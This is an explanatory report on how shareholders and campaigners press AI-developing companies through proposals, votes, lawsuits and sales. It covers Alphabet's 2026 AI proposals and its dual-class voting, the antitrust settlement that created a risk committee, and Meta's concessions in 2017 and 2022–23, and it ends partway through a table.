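# Investor leverage over technology firms: how shareholders and campaigners press AI developers

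## How shareholders can press a technology company

Shareholder pressure is an attempt by a company's part-owners to change how its managers run it, short of buying the whole company. Most of it is about money, but some is about the company's conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), a primer for the US Congress, gives two examples. In the early 1950s, a shareholder of the Greyhound bus company asked it to consider ending segregated seating in the South, and during the Vietnam War, shareholders of Dow Chemical asked it to stop making napalm. Investors now use the same tools on the listed companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), including Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, since June 2026, SpaceX.

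Investors do not agree on what these companies should do differently. Edelman Smithfield, a communications firm, surveyed more than 300 institutional investors (organisations that invest other people's money). According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy* (2026), they named faster AI-related growth than competitors as the AI factor that matters most to their investments. A preprint, *Technology governance shareholder activism*, argues that shareholders should prefer technologies with fewer harmful side effects on society than those executives prefer. This may be because one company's side effects can reduce the value of the other holdings of an investor who owns shares across the whole economy. The same fund can have both motives, so investor pressure may push a company towards faster growth or towards fewer harmful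 side effects.

### What a share entitles its holder to

The shareholders of an American corporation own it but do not run it. State law sets this division of power, and as of 2024 roughly 65% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, were chartered in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* places a company's business under the direction of its board, which delegates daily decisions to executives. Shareholders therefore cannot ordinarily use a vote to make a company drop a product or refuse a customer.

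A share carries a vote, access to the courts and the freedom to sell. The Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* requires a regular meeting to elect directors, and the provisions that follow it give each share one vote unless the company's charter, its founding document, provides otherwise. Shareholders also vote on mergers, charter changes and executive pay, though the "say on pay" vote is only advisory. Few shareholders attend the meeting, and most fill in a proxy card, a form that authorises someone else to cast their votes as they direct. The company sends the card with a proxy statement that describes each item. Much of the fighting between companies and campaigners is over what the company must print in these papers. The federal rules on them apply mainly to listed companies, so investors in a private AI developer depend far more on the contracts they signed.

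### The channels, from a meeting to a sale

Engagement, private dialogue between an investor and a company, usually comes first. The investor writes to the board or the investor relations staff, asks for a meeting, explains a concern and perhaps suggests a remedy such as a published policy. The company need not agree, and outsiders may hear of the talks only if they lead to a promise or a dispute. A small investor sometimes gets further by preparing a formal proposal. Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, reports that Inspire Investing, a conservative fund manager, picked 38 companies for proposals in 2026 and withdrew or never filed nearly two dozen of the proposals after successful talks.

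A shareholder proposal puts a request to all the other shareholders. Rule 14a-8, a federal rule first adopted in 1942, requires a company to print qualifying proposals in its voting papers. In September 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed to abolish the rule (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, 2026). The existing text, the SEC's *§240.14a-8 Shareholder proposals*, sets low requirements for filing. A filer must have held at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one, and may not pool holdings with others to reach these amounts. Each filer may submit one proposal per meeting, which may not exceed 500 words, including the supporting argument.

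The company can then print the proposal with a rebuttal, negotiate a withdrawal, or exclude the proposal on one of thirteen grounds. To exclude environmental and social proposals, companies most often argue that the matter is part of their "ordinary business". Of the 331 such proposals Westcott counted in the first half of 2026, companies excluded 18%, filers withdrew about a quarter, and about half came to a vote.

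The board can usually refuse to act on a proposal even if a majority of shareholders vote for it. State law generally treats a proposal that dictates a business decision as improper, so filers phrase it as a recommendation, which lawyers call "precatory". The main exception is a change to the bylaws, the company's internal rulebook, which shareholders in most states can adopt without the board's consent. In *CA v. AFSCME*, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that shareholders may use a bylaw to prescribe how the company makes a decision, but not the decision itself. A bylaw forbidding the sale of a particular product would probably fail that test. Binding wording does not attract votes either. The National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank, drafted several 2026 proposals as bylaws that would give a board committee oversight of sustainability and diversity programmes,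 and they averaged 0.9% support.

Proposals about AI do better than that. Zepralka, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Proxy Season*, count 20 of them in 2026, up from 12 in 2024. None that had come to a vote passed, and support ranged from 0% to 26%, with a median of about 10%. A company may exclude a recently defeated proposal if it won less than 5% on its first vote, less than 15% on its second, or less than 25% on a third or later one. A topic that keeps winning about 10% can therefore come back once before the company may exclude it for a time.

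Shareholders can vote against a director, but Delaware's default rule weakens that vote. Directors are elected by plurality, which means the nominees with the most votes fill the seats. With one candidate per seat, a single vote in favour is enough. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 216* explains the usual remedy, in which directors sign irrevocable resignations that take effect if they do not receive a specified level of support. Boards often still decide whether a defeated director leaves. In 2026 John Chevedden, an individual investor who files more shareholder proposals than anyone else in the United States, asked companies to make defeated directors leave within nine months. His proposals won an average of 14.8% of the vote.

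Directors seldom come close to defeat. Their average support in 2026 was 95.4% across the Russell 3000, a broad index of US companies, according to the law firm Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). After Amazon left seven of 13 proposals off its ballot that year, including one on responsible AI, the SOC Investment Group, a union coalition, campaigned against four directors, who still won 90% to 94% support. (Westcott's text gives these figures as votes against the directors, evidently a mistake, since the same passage describes overwhelming support.) At Service Corp International, however, 57% of votes went against the chair of the governance committee after the company had restricted shareholders' right to sue.

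An investor who wants seats on the board can nominate a rival slate. Rule 14a-8 does not cover elections, so the challenger must prepare its own voting papers and persuade other holders, initially at its own expense. Both sides must use a "universal" proxy card that lists all the candidates, so shareholders can choose some from each side. The result is binding, but many challengers settle before the vote. In 2026 the hedge fund Starboard Value pressed the travel site TripAdvisor to deploy AI faster and cut costs, and obtained four seats on a board enlarged to ten. Another fund, Irenic Capital Management, made a similar demand of Snap, which then announced that it would lay off 16% of its full-time staff and adopt more AI. It is unclear whether Snap would have done so anyway. An investor can also run a contest without nominating candidates. Trillium Asset Management, a values-based manager,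 threatened the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club with such a "zero slate" contest, in which it would have sought votes for a climate proposal and several governance proposals of its own, and BJ's kept the climate proposal on the ballot.

Shareholders can also sue. In a derivative suit, a shareholder brings a claim on the company's behalf, typically against its own directors for harming it, and any damages go to the company. A judgment is binding, but winning one is hard because Delaware courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide, calls this principle the business judgment rule. A shareholder who merely thinks a lawful AI contract is unwise or unethical therefore has a weak case. A deal that benefits a controlling shareholder gives a stronger basis for a suit, but Delaware now generally bars damages over such a deal if a properly constituted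 independent committee approved it, if disinterested shareholders approved it, or if it was fair.

Texas lets companies set an even higher threshold, in their charters or bylaws, by requiring shareholders to hold as much as 3% of the shares before bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion. A federal court in Texas has dismissed a case against Southwest Airlines because the plaintiff, who owned 100 shares, fell short of the threshold. Shareholders can also bring a narrower suit, asking a judge to make the company print a proposal. Six filers tried that in 2026. Three reached early settlements, one won an injunction and two lost.

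Shareholders can sell their shares, known as exit, without anyone's permission, but a sale does not oblige the company or anyone else to act. The buyer gets the votes that come with the shares. The company neither pays nor receives anything in the trade, so a sale can hurt it only indirectly, by lowering its share price, raising its cost of capital or creating bad publicity. Researchers dispute how large these effects are.

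### Who owns the shares, and who files the proposals

The largest outside holders of the big American technology companies are generally index fund managers, especially BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. An index fund copies a list such as the S&P 500, so its manager cannot easily drop one company over a contract it dislikes. Public pension funds, which invest for teachers and other public workers, also hold shares for decades. *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (Mahoney, 2026) puts the combined assets of the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include many of these funds, at about $5 trillion. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, invests the state's oil and gas wealth. In 2026 it backed a proposal on how Alphabet oversees risks from government AI contracts (Fortune, 2026).

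The investors who write such proposals are much smaller. A coalition of more than 40 firms, led by Zevin Asset Management, backed the Alphabet proposal. Together they managed $1.15 trillion, but they held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet directly, roughly 0.05% of a company worth $4.4 trillion. Insurance Journal (2026) lists similar groups behind the climate proposals to technology companies: the nonprofit As You Sow, Trillium, and the faith-based investors Mercy Investment Services and Presbyterian Life & Witness. Not all filers lean left. By Westcott's estimate, conservative groups submitted 152 of the 714 proposals of early 2026, and Chevedden alone, who mostly writes about voting rules and board structure, submitted more than 260.

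The investors who own the most shares are generally not the ones who file proposals, because they have less to gain from filing. A manager with a very large stake can usually get a meeting with the company by asking, so a 500-word proposal adds little. Index managers also compete on low fees, and if one of them spends money to improve a company, every rival fund that tracks the same index benefits equally without paying.

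Open pressure also carries legal and political risk for the three big index managers. US rules let an investor with more than 5% of a company file a short disclosure form only if it is not trying to influence control. In February 2025 SEC staff revised their guidance, making it less clear whether a large holder that engages with management still qualifies. Zepralka and colleagues say many passive investors changed their practices in response. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* that fund managers vote on behalf of savers whose preferences they know little about, which leaves the managers open to political attack. All three big index managers have reduced their support for climate proposals at technology companies and elsewhere.

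A small fund, by contrast, has good reason to file a proposal. It needs only a few thousand dollars of stock, and the company pays to put the proposal before every shareholder. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, objects to this arrangement. A faith-based fund's clients presumably chose it in part for its convictions, so they may still want it to file a proposal that wins only 10% of the vote. Filing also gives the fund some bargaining power even when nobody expects the proposal to pass, because a company may prefer a private promise to a public vote.

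### Proxy advisers

An institution with shares in several thousand companies must cast tens of thousands of votes a year, most of them within a few months. It buys help from a proxy adviser, a firm that studies the voting papers and recommends how to vote on each item. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis dominate the business. Their advice is not binding, but it correlates closely with results. In Cooley's figures for 2026, social proposals averaged 34% support when ISS backed them and 10% when ISS opposed them. Part of that gap may arise because ISS favours the kind of proposal that investors already like. By Westcott's count, ISS supported 68% of environmental and social proposals in 2021 but only 13% in 2026. Executives still take the firms seriously. Elon Musk, explaining why he wanted more control of Tesla, said he was not comfortable "building a robot army" there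 if recommendations from ISS and Glass Lewis could lead to his removal.

### Dual-class shares

Some founders avoid that risk with dual-class shares, which give some shares, usually the founders' own, more votes than others. If founders hold all the ten-vote shares and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founders need only slightly more than one-eleventh of the stock, about 9.1%, to hold a majority of the votes. At SpaceX, Musk owns about 42% of the rights to the company's cash flows but controls more than 80% of the votes, according to Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*. They find that the share of US firms listing with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025, with the recent growth concentrated in founder-led technology firms. A founder with more than half the votes can defeat any proposal, elect the board and block any attempt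 to end the dual-class structure. The economic case against the structure is less settled than critics suggest, as Adams and Ferreira judge the evidence on company value inconclusive and find no sign that chief executives of dual-class firms stay in office longer.

Companies controlled by founders or other insiders usually publish only one total for each vote, which doesn't show how other shareholders voted. Analysts therefore estimate this outside vote by assuming that insiders sided with management. A proposal can pass even when most of the outside vote did not support it. Since 2024, 88% of proposals to move a company's legal home from Delaware to Nevada or Texas have passed, yet Cooley estimates that at controlled companies only 30% of the outside vote was in favour. Outside votes cannot force a founder with a secure majority to give way, though the founder might still choose to.

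### Requests, contests and protests

Campaign tactics can be divided into requests, contests and protests. A request, such as a private meeting, an open letter or an advisory proposal, leaves the decision with the company. A contest uses a formal power that can bind or replace management, such as a vote against directors, a rival slate, a lawsuit or a complaint to a public authority. A protest harms the company's business or embarrasses it outside formal channels, through demonstrations, walkouts, boycotts or publicly announced selling. Employees and campaigners who own no shares can also protest. These are working categories, not legal ones, and a single campaign often uses all three.

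Advisory proposals are hard to classify as either requests or contests. Legally they are requests, but the two sides can fight over them as they would over an election. The filer seeks support from proxy advisers and large holders, while the company prints a rebuttal or tries to keep the item off the ballot. In 2026 the New York State Common Retirement Fund, a public pension fund, won the injunction mentioned above, which compelled BJ's to print a proposal on deforestation. The fund withdrew the proposal before the meeting, probably after reaching an agreement. The lawsuit was a contest because the court's order bound the company, but the proposal remained a request because the board could have ignored even a majority vote. It makes more sense to classify each step separately than to classify the whole campaign, particularly since shareholders whose advisory vote is ignored can oppose the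 directors' re-election a year later.

A publicly announced sale of shares is both an exit and a protest. A quiet sale is only an exit, and managers may never learn the reason for it. Announcing and explaining the sale may embarrass the company even if the trade is too small to move the share price. The seller loses its vote and its standing to file proposals. Under Rule 14a-8, if a shareholder files a proposal and then sells the required shares before the meeting, the company may exclude all of that shareholder's proposals for the next two calendar years. An investor who privately threatens to sell has given up nothing yet. The threat is still a request, though a public protest may follow if the company refuses.

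## Alphabet: votes that two founders can defeat

All ten shareholder proposals put to a vote at Alphabet's annual meeting on 5 June 2026 failed, including four explicitly about AI. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes, so nothing can pass if both oppose it. The published results therefore show little about what the other shareholders wanted, though this can be estimated.

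### Three classes of share

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares trade publicly and carry one vote each. Class B shares do not trade, belong mostly to the founders and carry ten votes each. Class C shares trade publicly but carry no votes, and Alphabet uses them to pay employees. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists about 5,824 million Class A, 836 million Class B and 5,456 million Class C shares in April 2026. Class B therefore made up 7% of the shares but 59% of the votes.

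Page held 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%. Their combined 52.7% was enough for the two founders to defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supported. Their Class B shares came to about 6% of all Alphabet stock, not counting any Class C shares they own. Neither founder has been an executive since December 2019, but both remain directors. They cannot sell their extra votes, because a Class B share turns into a Class A share when its owner sells it, according to an Alphabet prospectus distributed by the broker Stifel (2026).

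### What the filers asked for

The four AI proposals came from investors with different aims. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, asked for an annual report on the risks of training AI on data that Alphabet had obtained unethically or improperly, such as personal information and copyrighted works. Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian fund manager, wanted an outside assessment of what more Alphabet could do about falsehoods its AI generates. The pension plan of the United Church of Canada asked the board to add oversight of AI, including its effects on human rights, to the audit committee's charter. Inspire Investing, the conservative manager mentioned earlier, asked for a report on water use and AI that would cover only how Alphabet's water policies served long-term returns and leave out "non-fiduciary metrics".

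The board opposed all four, mainly arguing that Alphabet already did what was needed. On training data, it cited its system for tracking where data comes from and a control introduced in 2023 that lets web publishers keep their sites out of AI training. On misinformation, it cited more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which staff tried to provoke bad outputs, and SynthID, a hidden watermark for AI-generated content. The training-data filer had also asked how Alphabet measures whether such steps work, but the board said little about that.

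The table below gives the results for these four proposals and three others. The vote totals come from Alphabet's 11 June filing, as compiled in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis. The percentages are calculated from those totals, excluding abstentions, so some differ slightly from the vendor's.

| Proposal | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Support as counted | Estimate with all Class B votes removed | Estimate with only directors' and officers' Class B votes removed |
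|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data oversight | 1,511 | 10,807 | 12.3% | 38% | 33% |
| AI misinformation | 1,146 | 11,180 | 9.3% | 29% | 25% |
| Climate goals and AI's electricity demand | 907 | 11,427 | 7.4% | 23% | 20% |
| Data privacy, including government use of cloud and AI | 744 | 11,588 | 6.0% | 19% | 16% |
| AI in the audit committee's charter | 461 | 11,863 | 3.7% | 12% | 10% |
| Water use and AI | 185 | 12,131 | 1.5% | 5% | 4% |
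| One share, one vote | 3,847 | 8,503 | 31.2% | 96% | 83% |

### Estimating the outside vote

Alphabet does not publish its results by share class, so the usual estimate of the outside vote removes every Class B vote, on the assumption that it followed the board's recommendation. The 836 million Class B shares carry 8,358 million votes. On training data, subtracting them from the 10,807 million votes against leaves 2,449 million. Support among the remaining voters was then:

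1,511 ÷ (1,511 + 2,449) ≈ 38%

This is about three times the official figure, but it depends on how all the Class B holders voted. Alphabet's directors and officers own 92.2% of the class, and it is fairly safe to assume they followed the board's recommendation. The other 7.8% carries about 654 million votes, and nobody outside the company knows how its holders voted.

If all of them voted against the training-data proposal, the estimate of 38% stands. If none of them voted, only the directors' and officers' 7,703 million votes should be subtracted from the votes against, and support among Class A holders falls to 33%. If all of them voted for the proposal, 654 million of the votes in favour were theirs, and Class A holders would have cast 857 million votes for and 3,104 million against, which is 22% support.

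The 33% figure is the safest of the three if "outside" means everyone except directors and officers. Under that definition, the other Class B holders are also outsiders, so it does not matter how they voted. The range of 22% to 38% applies only to Class A holders.

The bottom of that range is possible but unlikely. Since Class B shares convert when sold, the people who still hold them are probably early investors and employees, or their families, and may tend to side with the founders. The totals also show that these holders did not always oppose the board. The water proposal won 185 million votes in all, so at least 469 million of the 654 million were not cast for it. Only 138 million votes were cast against re-electing Sundar Pichai, the chief executive.

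Even by the highest estimate, every AI proposal fell well short of a majority. The founders' votes exaggerated the margins of defeat, but most of the other votes were also against the proposals. If each Class B share had carried one vote instead of ten, and all those votes had still been cast against, the training-data proposal would have received about 32% of the vote.

The method is less reliable when a result is close to half. The vendor concludes that a majority of outside votes opposed Alphabet's executive pay, estimating support at about 41%. Removing only the directors' and officers' votes raises support to 49.5%. If the other Class B holders all voted against the pay plan, 58% of the Class A vote supported it. The evidence shows a lot of discontent over pay, but it doesn't clearly show that a majority of outside votes opposed the plan.

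The founders' votes also affect which proposals can return, because a repeated topic needs a minimum share of all votes, including theirs. The training-data proposal won about 12% in both 2025 and 2026, short of the 15% required on a second vote. Alphabet may therefore leave it off the ballot for a time, even though perhaps a third of outside votes favoured it.

### One share, one vote

The proposal with the most support concerned shareholder voting rights rather than AI. NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan and Mercy Investment Services asked the board to give every share one vote, phased in over about seven years. The standard method puts outside support at 96%. If the 654 million uncertain votes all went to the proposal, Class A support was still 80%. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in an investor network's database, reproduces the filers'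 own estimate of 98% for 2025. That estimate also excludes all the Class B votes, so the true figure may have been lower.

The official result barely changes from year to year. Support was 30.8% in 2023, based on the totals in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), and 30.7% in 2025, based on a copy of the company's voting report from Equibles. It cannot rise much. Assuming all the Class B votes went against the proposal in 2026, support would have been only about 32% even if every Class A vote cast had been in favour.

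The board argues that unequal votes protect the company from short-term pressure and have let it make large, risky investments, including in AI. Outside shareholders evidently disagree, but ending unequal voting would not necessarily make Alphabet more cautious about AI. The founders' votes protect management from all outside investors, including those who want faster AI-related growth.

Meta held a similar vote in 2026. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controlled 60.8% of the votes, and the proposal won 26.5%, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). If Zuckerberg voted against it, at least two-thirds of the other votes cast were in favour. Glass Lewis also reports near-majority support, apparently among Meta's outside shareholders, for a proposal that the company publish vote results by share class, which would make such estimates unnecessary.

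### Why average support fell

By Glass Lewis's count, average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. These averages include the founders' votes. Amazon has no dual-class shares, so the average can fall just because more of a year's proposals are at Alphabet and Meta.

Between 2025 and 2026, most of the fall seems to come from a change in which proposals reached the ballot. Proposals that came back did about as well as before:

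- The training-data proposal went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta.
- A proposal on AI data centres and emissions targets went from 20.1% to 18.4% at Amazon.
- The climate proposal at Alphabet went from 8.2% to 7.4%.

Meanwhile, the number of AI proposals at the three companies reached double digits for the first time, and some of the new ones won very little support. The water and audit-committee proposals at Alphabet won 1.5% and 3.7%, and a proposal for a worker-oriented AI council at Amazon won 0.001%. The Amazon vote was so low that someone probably raised the proposal at the meeting itself, after most shareholders had voted using the company's papers. A proposal raised this way at Alphabet's 2023 meeting won 8,959 votes out of 12.8 billion. If Glass Lewis counted the Amazon proposal, it pulled the average down.

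At least one relatively popular proposal was also missing from the 2026 ballot. It requested an independent assessment of how Google's AI-driven advertising affects human rights, and had won 14.3% of the vote, according to PRI, apparently in 2025. Amazon also changed the mix of proposals put to a vote in 2026 by excluding seven, including one on responsible AI.

Glass Lewis suggests that investors dislike proposals that dictate how a board should organise itself, unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. It adds that investors may worry about overloading audit committees. This could explain why the audit-committee proposal, which specified both the committee and the document to change, did poorly. It does not explain why the water proposal, which asked only for a report, did worse. Vancity's request for an outside assessment asked for more than a report, yet it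 won 9.3%.

Weak arguments may better explain the water case. Alphabet already publishes water figures for each data centre location, and Inspire did not identify a specific failure. The National Legal and Policy Center, by contrast, listed regulatory inquiries and privacy settlements. Glass Lewis is not neutral, since it advises many of the investors whose votes it explains.

A filer's politics do not always decide how investors vote. Social proposals from groups opposed to environmental, social and governance (ESG) investing averaged 2% support at technology companies in 2026, according to Cooley. One such group, the National Legal and Policy Center, won about six times that at Alphabet. Its concerns about privacy and copyright probably appealed to investors who would reject most conservative proposals.

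Large investors have also become less willing to support environmental and social proposals in general. This may explain much of the drop between 2024 and 2025, although the 2024 average is based on fewer than ten proposals. It explains the 2026 drop less well, because average support for such proposals across the US market levelled off at 10% that year after falling for four years, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Post Season Report* (2026). The report attributes this partly to less prescriptive wording and fewer new topics. At the three technology companies, however, filers of AI proposals introduced several new topics.

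### How the largest investors voted

BlackRock owned about 6.1% of Alphabet's Class A shares and Vanguard about 8.5%, according to filings from early 2024, the latest that Alphabet cites for their holdings. It is unclear how these two managers or State Street voted on the individual AI proposals in 2026, but the voting records that US funds must file with the SEC each year would show this.

If their stakes have not changed much, the vote totals rule out some ways BlackRock and Vanguard could have voted. BlackRock held about 357 million Class A shares and Vanguard about 494 million. Neither can have voted its whole stake for the water proposal, which won 185 million votes, and they cannot both have fully backed the data privacy proposal, which won 744 million. They could have voted either way on training data. If both opposed that proposal, and all the Class B votes went against it too, about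 49% of the other outside shareholders' votes were in favour. BlackRock and Vanguard cannot both have cast their full stakes against the one share, one vote proposal, because shareholders other than directors and officers cast at most about 800 million votes against it.

The three managers' wider record suggests that they defer to boards. They have reduced their support for climate proposals, and they rarely back challengers in board elections. Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* cites figures from the data provider Diligent, apparently for 2025, showing that Vanguard voted for 8.6% of the candidates who ran against companies' own nominees, State Street for 11% and BlackRock for 14%.

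Their votes may also be getting harder to predict. Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs (2026) write in *2026 Proxy Season Trends* that the voting blocs companies used to rely on are fracturing. Vanguard, for example, reorganised in January 2026, and its subsidiaries now report their holdings separately.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund is more open about its votes, because its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, publishes them with reasons. Before the Alphabet meeting, the fund announced its support for the data privacy proposal mentioned earlier, which concerned government AI contracts. Nolan (2026) reported in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that this had added momentum to the vote. The proposal still won only 6.0% of the total vote, or up to about 19% of the outside vote.

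The fund did not support every proposal about AI. A record from Norges Bank Investment Management, for what appears to be the same meeting, shows that it rejected the climate proposal because it saw no significant gaps in how the company managed or reported the risk. It opposed a report on the sourcing of AI data at another meeting for the same reason, according to Norges Bank Investment Management. The fund has also become more selective, backing 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 in 2024, according to the pensions magazine IPE (2026). A filer who wants the fund's vote apparently needs to show a specific gap in what the company does, not just that AI is risky.

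### Where the risk committee came from

In October 2025, Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee risks, including legal, policy and reputational ones, that the audit committee had previously overseen. The board had agreed to create the committee six months earlier, to settle a lawsuit. The audit-committee proposal did not prompt the change, although the vendor's analysis of the 2026 meeting suggests that it did. The proposal's text criticises charter changes that Alphabet made in October 2025, so the filers finished it after the committee existed.

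Two public pension funds had brought that suit, one for Detroit's police and firefighters and the other for employees of Bucks County. According to Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025), a filing by the funds' lawyers, the funds first obtained papers from the board under a Delaware law that lets shareholders inspect a company's internal records. They then brought derivative claims, alleging that Alphabet's leaders had failed for over a decade to control the company's antitrust risks. The defendants included Pichai, Page and Brin, Insurance Journal reported.

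The board approved a settlement in April 2025. Alphabet agreed to create the committee, spend $500 million on compliance within ten years, and preserve staff messages that are relevant to compliance. The judge entered final judgment that October, and the court retained power to enforce the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025).

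The best evidence of what caused the change is a July 2025 hearing, recorded in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025). Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, told the judge that the committee "is a hundred percent this lawsuit". He did not think the company would otherwise have agreed to it, and said the two sides had fought harder over it than over the money. Feldman wanted the judge to approve the settlement, so he had a reason to make the suit look productive. The funds' lawyers had a stronger one, as the judge mentioned a possible fee of $80 million. Still, the board created the committee after approving a settlement that included it, which makes the basic claim credible.

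Alphabet gave its shareholders a different account. In the 2026 proxy statement, the board listed the committee among governance improvements "informed by feedback gathered from direct engagement with our shareholders". The chair's letter attributed the committee to the board's commitment to oversight and did not mention the lawsuit.

The suit's role in the rest of the settlement is less clear. The judge, Rita Lin, thought government investigations had probably prompted many of the internal reforms, which Alphabet had begun before it settled. The $500 million may not have been new money either. Alphabet had spent $11 million on its main compliance project in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024. At the 2024 rate, it would have spent $780 million over ten years without the settlement. Feldman replied that the project was only the closest comparison available, and he expected Alphabet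 to spend the $500 million well before the deadline.

The committee was therefore a response to investors' lawsuit over antitrust, not to their requests about AI. The founders' voting majority could not block the suit, because a judge would have decided it rather than shareholders. Only investors with a plausible legal claim can take that route. The pension funds could point to a series of antitrust cases against Google, but an investor who thinks a lawful AI product is dangerous usually has nothing comparable.

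In the settlement talks, the funds' lawyers listed the integration of AI into Google's services among the compliance problems they wanted to address, though their main worry was that Alphabet would use its market power to favour its own AI products. Feldman said that much of the $500 million might eventually go towards complying with European AI regulation.

Investors concerned about AI and human rights seem to have lost ground in one respect. According to the filers of the audit-committee proposal, the October 2025 charters removed the explicit duty to oversee civil and human rights, which Alphabet had added in 2020. The board replied that the full board oversees AI and that the new committee deals with AI-related risks "as needed". That committee met once in 2025, and by April 2026 it had the same three members as the audit committee.

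Better evidence that AI investors had influenced the board would be minutes from before April 2025 that discuss their proposals, a filer's agreement to withdraw a proposal in exchange for the committee, or a charter that adopted the filers' wording on AI and human rights. The board rejected that wording in 2026, saying that broad categories let its committees adapt as risks change.

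## Meta: when a founder with a voting majority gave way

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13.4% of Meta but controls about 60.6% of its votes. That majority let him defeat all ten shareholder proposals in May 2026. But in 2017 he dropped a plan to issue non-voting shares days before a trial over it, and in the winter of 2022–23 Meta cut staff and spending soon after investors demanded it. When investors objected to its AI spending in 2025, Meta spent more. Other shareholders could not have outvoted him in any of these cases, so something other than votes must explain the concessions.

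### The non-voting shares of 2016

In April 2016 Facebook, now Meta, proposed to give every shareholder two new non-voting Class C shares for each share they already owned. Zuckerberg had promised to give away 99% of his family's wealth during his lifetime. Most of that wealth was in Class B shares, which carry ten votes each but, like Alphabet's, lose the extra votes when sold. The plan would have let him sell the new shares and keep the old ones. According to Brattle, an economics consultancy that worked on the shareholders' side, shareholders expected that his stake could fall from about 15% to 5% while he kept more than half the votes.

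The plan would have given every other shareholder the same new shares as Zuckerberg, but the objection was that he would keep the same power with less of his own money at risk. He would lose 15 cents of every dollar the company wasted if he held a 15% stake, but only five cents if he held 5%.

Public shareholders cast 80% of their votes against the plan, according to KTMC, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs, but Zuckerberg's own votes carried it. Investors then sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law. They brought a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Fox Business' *Facebook Abandons Plans to Change Share Structure, Avoiding Lawsuit* (2017) reports the investors' claim that conflicts of interest had tainted the board's decision. Facebook held off issuing the shares while the case was pending.

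The board abandoned the plan on 21 September 2017, five days before Zuckerberg was due to testify at the start of the trial. The investors who had sued to stop the plan got what they wanted without a ruling. A spokesperson said only that withdrawing it was in the best interests of Facebook and its shareholders, according to TheWrap's *Facebook Withdraws Reclassification of Non-Voting Shares*.

Zuckerberg gave a different reason. He wrote that Facebook's share price had risen so much that he could fund his philanthropy and still keep control for "20 years or more", as quoted in the Daily Herald's *Facebook nixes plan for new stock class ahead of court fight*. KTMC was less sure, calculating that he could give away about $10 billion of stock without losing control, up from $6 billion before the share price rose.

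So far, Zuckerberg's forecast has been correct. His share of the votes rose from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6% in 2026, partly because Meta bought back and cancelled other people's shares (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*). He therefore lost less by giving way in 2017 than his opponents expected.

### Altimeter's letter and the cuts of 2022–23

On 24 October 2022 Brad Gerstner, head of the technology hedge fund Altimeter Capital, published an open letter to Zuckerberg and Meta's board. Altimeter owned about 0.1% of the company. The letter was only a request, and Altimeter did not back it with a lawsuit or rival board candidates.

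It came at a bad time for Meta. In July the company had reported its first fall in revenue. Its shares had lost more than 60% of their value since January, Botros (2022) reported, and Zuckerberg's fortune had shrunk by over $70 billion since he renamed the company a year earlier. The new name referred to the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds on which Meta was spending at least $10 billion a year.

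Gerstner wanted Meta to reduce its staff by at least 20%, cut annual capital spending by at least $5 billion, to $25 billion, and spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse. Tech Newsday's *Altimeter wants Meta to cut spending and jobs* (2022) adds that he expected these steps to double annual free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, to $40 billion. His demands were about returns, and he did not object to AI. Payment Expert's *Time to get fit* (2022) reports that he hoped a smaller metaverse budget would let investors concentrate on the core business and on "the breakthroughs in AI".

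Meta's first response was close to a refusal. In its results two days later, it forecast capital spending of $34–39 billion for 2023, larger metaverse losses, and about the same number of staff at the end of 2023 as in September 2022. The shares fell by about a quarter the next day. On 9 November Zuckerberg announced more than 11,000 layoffs, about 13% of the workforce. In February 2023 Meta lowered its capital spending forecast to $30–33 billion, and in March it announced another 10,000 job cuts.

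The table below compares Altimeter's requests with Meta's published results. Reality Labs, Meta's metaverse division, also makes products such as smart glasses, so its losses are only a rough measure of metaverse spending.

| Altimeter's request | Meta's position by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| At least 20% fewer staff | About 23% fewer than in September 2022 |
| Capital spending of $25 billion a year | $28.1 billion in 2023, down from $32.0 billion in 2022 |
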